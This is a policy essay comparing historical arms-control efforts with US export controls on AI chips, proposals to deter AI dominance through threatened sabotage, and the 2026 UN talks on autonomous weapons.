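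War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the share of Americans who either supported bombing both Hiroshima and Nagasaki or wished Truman had dropped many more bombs fell from 76 per cent in 1945 to 31 per cent in 2015. But people may disapprove of a past attack and still support a new one when told in a survey that it would save American soldiers.

These surveys seriously weaken the claim that the American public holds a taboo, but they are less of a problem for the claim that leaders feel restrained. Eisenhower's government worried about the public reaction it expected, and a president can be cautious because he overestimates the public's aversion. Still, this kind of restraint could disappear if a president read the polls during a desperate war.

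### Bombing from the air

In 1899 governments agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. By 1907 Britain had come to support the ban, but France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Governments did agree not to bombard undefended towns by any means, but within weeks of war breaking out in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

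German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, while some 700,000 British soldiers died. But the raids caused lasting fear, which led Britain to head efforts at the League of Nations to prohibit bombing in the early 1930s, even as its air force invested heavily in long-range bombers. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet had argued that bombing cities would cause panic and quickly end a war. Many people also believed that no defence could stop bombers, which made striking first seem the safest course.

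When war began in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw, saying it was a defended city. Poland had little ability to retaliate. Hitler was more careful with Britain, and forbade air attacks even on its navy unless Britain attacked first.

Restraint between Britain and Germany broke down in stages. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain responded by bombing oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered mass attacks on British cities. By the end of the war, the Royal Air Force estimated that it had destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than 20 German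 cities.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute this escalation to accident, miscalculation and anger. The restraint was already fragile because British bombers were so inaccurate that attacks on factories also hit the cities around them. A rule that allows bombing near cities makes mistakes almost inevitable. If a night of raids has a 1 per cent chance of an accidental violation, the chance of at least one in 100 nights is 63 per cent. Commanders could keep gas in storage, by contrast, and any use of it was clearly a decision to escalate.

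### Submarines

Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, when most delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. The other powers rejected the ban. Governments relied instead on the existing rules for attacks on merchant ships. Those rules required a warship to warn a merchant ship, search it for forbidden cargo and make sure the crew was safe before sinking it.

A submarine could hardly follow the rules that required warships to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. It had to surface, which made it easy to sink, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships and secretly told their captains to fire on any submarine that pursued them. Germany began to attack without warning in 1915 and sank the *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests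 led Germany to scale back these attacks, but in January 1917 it returned to unrestricted attacks in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States declared war three months later.

Britain tried to ban submarines at the Washington conference, but France and others objected. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules without making them easier to follow. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, but he began to relax the order within weeks. The United States, whose outrage over submarine attacks had helped bring it into the First World War, ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

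Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better than the rules governments adopted for submarines. A ban would have been clearer, but navies that depended on submarines had no reason to accept it. The adopted rules failed because they required submarines to give up stealth, their main advantage. Requiring a person to approve each attack could similarly take away one advantage of autonomous weapons, which is that they can keep fighting when the enemy jams their communications.

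### Limits on navies

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage each country could have in battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, without trying to change how ships fought. France and Italy were each allowed 1.75 tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Talks on smaller ships failed in 1927, but a treaty signed in London in 1930 covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

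Japan had long resented its smaller share. It withdrew from the talks in 1935 and let the limits expire the next year. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits with an "escalator clause" that allowed them to build more if Japan stayed out.

Scharre and Lamberth describe the naval treaties as short-lived, which is a little harsh given that they lasted 14 years. The limits ended when one of the main powers no longer accepted the rank the treaty had assigned it.

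### Crossbows and Japanese guns

Pope Urban II banned the crossbow in 1097 and a church council did so again in 1139, but neither gave a reason in the decree. There is little evidence for the popular story that they banned it because it let a peasant kill a knight. The 1139 ban also covered archers, though armies had used ordinary bows for centuries, and it applied only to attacks on Christians.

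Scharre and Lamberth still find the political explanation the most plausible, because nobles despised the crossbow and it took little training to use. They reject the idea that people objected to killing from a distance, since ordinary bows had a longer range. The ban failed, and crossbows were widely used by the end of the twelfth century. By then, even rulers who disliked them had hired crossbowmen.

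Japan's armies largely stopped using guns, but Japan as a whole did not give them up. In the popular account, the samurai gave up guns because they loved their swords, and Noel Perrin's book *Giving up the Gun*, on which Scharre and Lamberth rely heavily, does describe a cultural preference for swords. But the government continued to order 250 to 300 small guns every second year, enough over a century to arm about 3 per cent of Japan's half a million samurai. Farmers also continued to use guns to keep wild animals off their crops.

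Peace explains Japan's turn away from guns better than culture does. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers had carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592, so the samurai had no fixed objection to them. After 1603 the Tokugawa government had no strong rivals at home and no dangerous neighbours, and it fought little apart from a rebellion in 1637. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot weighing six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot.

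England tried a similar restriction without that security. In 1523 Henry VIII banned anyone who earned less than £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later he went to war with France and allowed every male aged 16 or over to have a gun.

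## Keeping a technology from rivals

Henry VIII's law kept guns from his poorer subjects while his own soldiers still used them. Governments often try to keep weapons from rival states in the same way. In the two-state game, a government that denies its rival a weapon is trying to be the only one armed, which would gain it V. It gives up no weapons and needs cooperation only from other suppliers of the technology, not from the rival. But the rival would lose L, so it has a strong reason to smuggle the technology, find another supplier or make its own.

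### Nuclear weapons, missiles and dual-use goods

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the most successful attempt to keep a weapon from spreading, partly because countries that renounce nuclear weapons get civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks in return. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American protection and pressure also helped to dissuade allies such as South Korea from building them.

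India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export rules. Inspectors cannot take back knowledge once it has spread. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

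Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime refuse most exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The regime made it harder for Argentina, Egypt and Iraq to develop the Condor II missile, which Argentina abandoned under American pressure. But North Korea and China are not members. North Korea sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan, and China sold armed drones to countries that the United States had refused to supply. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules so that American companies could sell more drones. Suppliers outside an arrangement can therefore weaken it both by selling the technology and by giving members a reason to sell it too.

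The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including electronics. Its 42 members agree on lists of sensitive items and tell each other about some of their sales, but each government decides for itself what to export. This has made national rules more alike and probably slowed some sales. But the arrangement didn't stop Russia, a member, from putting Western electronics in the missiles it fired at Ukraine. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block them. To keep AI chips from China, the United States needed a smaller group of partners.

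### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials said China was using such technology to speed up military planning, commit human rights abuses and develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The rule also covered civilian buyers of these dual-use chips.

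Advanced chips were easier to keep from rivals because the industry had so few suppliers. The American company Nvidia designed most of the leading chips, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines in 2023.

The first threshold combined a chip's computing speed with how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which calculated as fast as a restricted chip but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

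TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800 for a single chip, or lower if the chip packed a lot of computing into a small area. Manufacturers can see from any numerical threshold what they may still sell, and Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the limits.

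The policy changed in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they sold for use in the United States. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

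The US government kept Nvidia's best chips from China and taxed the sale of older ones. Trump never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China. The older H200 was two generations behind the company's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they could not buy. After the controls began, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there rented out computing time to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not explicitly mention renting, though BIS now maintains that the rule always covered it.

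A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers renting access to chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work among them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

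Exporters must also find out who the data centre's customers are, and treat it as a warning sign if its operator can't or won't say. Operators that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. It repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced.

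The day after BIS released the new rule, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned days earlier. The November rule did not withdraw the January policy, so at the end of 2026 the US government was still willing to consider sales that Nvidia no longer wanted to make.

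### What the controls have achieved

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The smuggling and renting suggest that the controls had some effect, because companies wouldn't have gone to the trouble if they could have bought equally good chips at home.

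Chinese manufacturers have made progress on substitutes. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without ASML's best machines. Huawei also makes AI chips. China's government has since turned away American chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing wanted companies to use domestic processors. But the government let several large internet companies obtain about 10,000 each.

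Beijing's refusal could mean that Chinese chips had become good enough, or that the government was willing to slow down its AI companies to protect its chipmakers. The second explanation fits better with the companies' continued interest in renting American chips abroad. In either case, being denied American chips had given China a reason not to depend on them, even when Washington would sell them.

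The gap between American and Chinese AI models is also hard to interpret. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimated that it was probably only months in 2025. This does not necessarily mean that almost three years of controls had failed, because without them the gap could have been smaller or could have favoured China. Chinese companies had bought many chips before the rules tightened, and researchers everywhere could learn from published work. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, trained one of them on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the shortage of advanced chips, not money.

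None of this measures whether the controls held back China's armed forces, which was their stated purpose. Training a leading general-purpose model takes a huge number of chips, but software that recognises vehicles or steers a drone needs far fewer. An army would also get scarce chips first. The controls are therefore better suited to slowing China's largest AI companies than to keeping AI out of its weapons.

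### Time, money and rivalry

The best argument for the controls is that they gain time. A lead of even a year could help if the United States used it to make its own systems safer or to negotiate from a stronger position. If it used the year to build better weapons, China would have more reason to catch up, and the lead would have made neither side safer.

Opponents say that denial deprives American companies of a large market and helps their competitors. In April 2026 Huang told an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The immediate loss seems small. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its last quarter before the halt, about 2 per cent of its revenue.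 The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on renting could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Kress expected no effect because so many other customers were waiting (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

A more serious long-term drawback is that the controls encourage Chinese self-reliance. China had wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, but the controls guaranteed its chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products. If those chipmakers eventually match Nvidia, the United States will have lost this leverage. Supporters of the controls reply that China would have pursued independence anyway and could have achieved it sooner with Western chipmaking machines. The outcome probably depends more on the machines than on the chips, because a country that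 can't make the machines will struggle to produce enough good chips.

The controls could also deepen the rivalry they respond to. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It warns that the United States could provoke a race in which it might fall behind, be drawn into a war or lose control of its own AI. If the paper is right about China, this would be an example of the security dilemma, because the United States would be helping to create the competitor it fears.

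### Whether denial helps or hinders mutual limits

Keeping a technology from rivals can make a mutual agreement easier to reach later. The state that imposes the restrictions gains something to offer in negotiations, and fewer states can make the technology, so fewer have to agree to limits. If exporters had to find out where their chips go and who uses them, inspectors could also use those records later to check compliance with an agreement on computing.

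A state that is behind in a technology may see any equal limit as an attempt to keep it behind. Japan left the naval treaties because it resented its lower rank, and Chinese officials already suspected American motives. Smuggled chips also make an agreement harder to verify because nobody has declared them, and American exporters' records would not cover chips made by a separate Chinese industry.

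The United States and the Soviet Union together supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, often cited as a model for AI, because neither wanted other countries to have the bomb. The chip controls are one rival's policy against the other, so CoCom is a closer precedent. Through CoCom, the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The superpowers negotiated SALT I and the INF Treaty during those years, so denying a rival technology doesn't make mutual limits impossible. CoCom was not the reason for those agreements, however. The superpowers negotiated them because both had large arsenals and each wanted the other to accept limits.

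If this pattern holds for AI, the United States and China are more likely to agree on limits once both have powerful AI and fear it. They might cooperate sooner to keep the technology from terrorists, since neither would have to give up anything it wants to keep.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Denial can go beyond refusing to sell. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their reasoning has four steps:

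1. A state that fully automates AI research could quickly reach superintelligence. Its rivals would then face domination if the state controlled the system and possibly destruction if it did not.
2. The rivals would not wait for this. They could corrupt the project's training runs in secret, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres and power supply.
3. Each state would expect such an attack and so would not make the attempt.
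4. States could make this standoff safer by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

The threat is to act before the rival succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterwards as in mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this approach to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

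Critics doubt that a state would know when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI progresses in many small steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a state could move toward fully automated AI research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. It adds that once research was fully automated, rivals might not have time to react. Inspections could help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack if a rival crosses a line, but without inspections they can't tell whether it has.

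Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice if the grid failed. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, but no government has treated that as a reason for sabotage, and it isn't obvious what further change would give them a reason.

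Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined state. MIRI points out that developers can go back to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let G be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, C what it loses if the bid fails, and q the chance that sabotage makes it fail. The bid isn't worthwhile if

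q ≥ G/(G + C)

With G = 100 and C = 10, sabotage has to work at least 91 per cent of the time. If the rivals also threaten punishment that raises C to 100, it has to work only 50 per cent of the time. A state that doubts its sabotage will work often enough therefore has to threaten something worse. MIRI expects a threat against data centres to become a threat of war in this way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee that the rival's bid will fail, because it would slow the rival down, make it spend money on defence and push it towards less dangerous methods. That is a reasonable argument for sabotage as a way to gain time, but deterrence was supposed to stop the rival from making the bid at all.

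Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, considers the threat dangerous and not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with what he and two colleagues earlier called "an intensity verging on paranoia", and might start a war by misreading what it saw. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left.

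Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. A state that feared for its survival might attack even without a written doctrine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise warns that fear of an American lead could tempt other countries into preventive conflict. But a doctrine can change what governments prepare for, and officers who have planned and rehearsed an attack on data centres may find it easier to recommend one.

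The two sides disagree on whether states should defend their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave them vulnerable, because a heavily defended project looks like a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants both countries to pledge not to attack, and to disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that neither expects an attack to work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. If it came in a sudden leap, defended data centres would let one state make that leap safe from attack. If it came slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, no state would gain enough at any one moment to justify a war, and defences would reassure both countries.

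Threats could also support a mutual agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals won't accept a halt to AI development unless they can detect and stop violations, and that deterrence would give them a reason to negotiate inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that permits narrowly targeted airstrikes on a state that keeps building superintelligence after diplomacy fails. MIRI would set the limits at an earlier stage, on chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily than automated research.

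Iraq's obstruction of inspectors suggests that a state that has openly threatened to sabotage data centres will find it hard to persuade a rival to let its inspectors inside.

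## What states have agreed and refused on military AI

Governments use export controls and threats of sabotage to hold back their rivals. Since 2013 they have also discussed limits on their own military AI. These talks have produced principles, pledges and the outline of a possible agreement, but no treaty.

### What to expect for four uses

The criteria for restricting weapons yield different results for different uses of military AI. The table applies five of them, mostly from Scharre and Lamberth, to four uses. The ratings are rough judgements, made after most of the events they are supposed to predict. A correct prediction therefore gives the criteria little support, but a wrong one is still evidence against them.

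| | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Autonomous defence against missiles or vehicles | AI targeting support | AI in nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High | Very high | High | Low, except to guarantee retaliation |
| Perceived horror | High | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Clarity of a rule | Fairly clear | Fairly clear | Unclear | Clear for the launch itself, unclear for early warning |
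| Ease of checking | Poor | Poor for software, better for location | Very poor | Very poor |
| States that must agree | Many | Many | Many | Nine |
| **Prediction** | Many states want a ban, but leading powers refuse | No ban, perhaps limits on operation | General principles only | A pledge between nuclear powers |

Autonomous weapons aimed at people are useful and frightening. They can keep working when their signals are jammed, and one soldier can send out many of them. Automatic defences horrify few people, and they are even harder to give up because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide.

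Targeting support is useful because it is fast. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report by The Guardian, the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have been working at once. A rule on targeting support would have to define which software it covers, and a program that sorts satellite photographs may differ only slightly from one that recommends a strike.

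By contrast, a president who can already order a nuclear launch gains little from software that makes the decision instead. A government gains more from such software if it fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to allow retaliation in that case, but by most accounts it still needed a few officers in a bunker to carry out the launch.

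### From the first talks to an agreed text

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons. They held informal discussions from 2014 and set up the group of government experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which did not forbid any weapon. Two of the principles are that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

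The group became more specific in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, governments agreed in that year's report that they should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations. They also agreed not to deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Governments had therefore already agreed in 2023 to some of what the group adopted in 2026.

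Later in 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a single draft and kept revising it. According to a United Nations transcript, he thought this had moved delegations from stating political positions to discussing legal, military and technical details.

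On 4 September, a few hours before the mandate ran out, diplomats were still worried about whether they would agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). That afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The official date is 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

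### What the elements would prohibit and restrict

The elements would prohibit some uses of autonomous weapons and require governments to regulate the rest. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 shows what each of these two tiers contained before the final bargaining.

The draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon that could not comply with the laws of war, for example because it was inherently indiscriminate. It also prohibited using one if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and it prohibited attacks on civilians. Under the second tier, governments were to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by:

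- limiting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's intervention
- making sure that someone could deactivate it in time, or that it would disable itself
- using it only within a defined perimeter and against military objects

Suppose an army sends twenty drones to destroy tanks. Under this draft, commanders might confine them to one valley for two hours, limit each to one attack, and keep the ability to recall them. Without such limits, the drones could search for tanks anywhere until their batteries ran out.

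The practical limits in the second tier would change more than the prohibitions in the first, which largely repeat existing law. The law already forbids armies to attack civilians with any weapon, so a government that promises not to attack them with autonomous weapons accepts no new restriction. But most of the practical limits were worded with "should", so they are recommendations.

The United States, Russia and some other governments then weakened the text in September. Human Rights Watch says they removed references to the weapons' design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict, which matters if police forces acquire the weapons. The ICRC had warned in August that police forces could acquire them, and that their use in policing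 would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

Removing traceability also makes violations harder to prove. If a drone keeps no usable record of why it attacked, investigators may not be able to tell whether an officer chose the target, the software misidentified it, or someone set the drone's limits badly.

Several governments described other losses at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil's delegate said the final version did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. France listed subjects the group still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a system may alter its own mission. The American delegate also said the group needed more time to discuss modifications. Questions about modification matter more for AI than for older weapons because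 an army can change the software without building a new weapon.

States also disagree about what control means in the agreed phrase "control and human judgment." Turkey said it does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. Italy's delegate said people can exercise control directly or indirectly. An army might therefore claim to control a weapon because an officer set its limits before launch, while another government might expect that officer to be able to stop it after launch.

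In another United Nations transcript, the chair clarifies part of the definition by distinguishing a "specific group of targets" that soldiers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A drone that looks for any tank would fall under the definition, but a missile fired at one identified column of tanks apparently might not, even if it steers itself.

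### People and objects as targets

The elements do not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The July 2026 draft had no such ban and no longer included an earlier provision limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC urged governments to add the ban and restore the provision.

Its reason for the restriction on objects is that some targets are military only for a while. Soldiers might use a civilian bus for an hour and then return it to its normal route. Software that still listed the bus as a target could kill the passengers. A tank does not become civilian in this way, though its crew may surrender.

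The ICRC makes a similar case for the ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, or whose target profile represents people. Because the ban depends on what the software is designed to detect, it would still allow a system to attack a tank with people inside.

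The criteria correctly predicted that leading powers would refuse to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and that automatic defences would stay legal. But they also suggest that governments should find it easier to accept strict rules for weapons aimed at people than for automatic defences, and the agreed elements do not distinguish between the two. One reason may be that the same drone can attack both trucks and soldiers, and an army that wants drones to attack trucks may not want to prove that they can't attack soldiers.

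### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee votes in the autumn and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Newspapers often describe the committee's vote as the Assembly's, so readers can easily compare the wrong figures.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | Main request |
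|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the UN Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the CCW elements |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No vote by late November | Negotiations on rules |

In the committee vote on 29 October 2026, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

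Support in the committee rose from 156 votes in 2025 to 163 in 2026. The full Assembly's 164 votes in 2025 came from a different stage of voting, so the committee's slightly lower total in 2026 does not show a decline. The 2026 draft was also more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) had criticised the previous year's text because it did not call for negotiations to begin urgently. The large majority for a more demanding text is better evidence of support than the vote totals alone.

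The United States moved in the other direction, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. The later drafts called for more, so the change reflects both their content and the new administration.

Fewer states support a commitment as it becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument. By September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, and only seven sponsored the proposal to start them in November. Some governments may be ready to negotiate and simply not have signed the relevant statement, but clearly more governments vote for a non-binding resolution than would work for a treaty.

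### The conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference open negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference had five days to decide, and Russia used much of that time on procedure, blocking the agenda on the first day. Before the meeting, Excélsior reported that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there.

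At the talks that ended on 21 November, Russia refused to allow the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

The two years are a compromise on length. Campaigners and the ICRC wanted one year of negotiations, while the United States had proposed in early October a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. States postponed the question of legal status.

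Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. Løvold objects that opponents can delay again when the parties decide whether to adopt the instrument as a protocol. His case is stronger than Nakamitsu's, because Russia could block a protocol in 2028 for the same reasons as in 2026, and the mandate doesn't limit any weapon in the meantime.

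### Why governments disagree

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that existing law fully applied, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia also wanted the expert group to remain a "forum for discussions". The claim about civilians may prove true of some weapons, but Russia is fighting a war in which both sides want more capable drones, so it would have had reason to oppose a treaty even if it thought the claim false.

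The United States also relies on existing law. Its delegate wanted the group to work out how the present rules apply and to let governments exchange information about their practices. He called for a mandate of several years and more meetings, because the details would take time. A government that didn't want to be bound would ask for the same thing, so the request doesn't show which motive mattered more. But diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that in November Russia, the other opponent, obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

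The disagreement over existing law is partly about whether anyone can apply it. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon an army uses, so a new rule would add little if commanders understood their weapons and obeyed the law. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law places duties on states and people. If nobody could foresee what a system would do, a court may struggle to find a person who intended the crime or should have prevented it. Rules on testing and traceability would help with this, so removing those words in September was a substantial loss.

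China has avoided a final position. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is deliberate, since China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". China abstained in October. In November, according to Antena 3, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. By then Russia was blocking the talks, so they risked nothing by saying this. China has also narrowly defined the weapons it would ban. Its 2018 paper included only systems that, among other things, no one could stop once they had started, and few armies would want to build such systems.

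European governments agree that people must keep control, but they differ on whether the rules should be binding. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted negotiations at once. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the arms-developing countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. This fits Britain reasonably well, since Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises the British government for promoting the CCW as the place for talks without agreeing that negotiations should come next.

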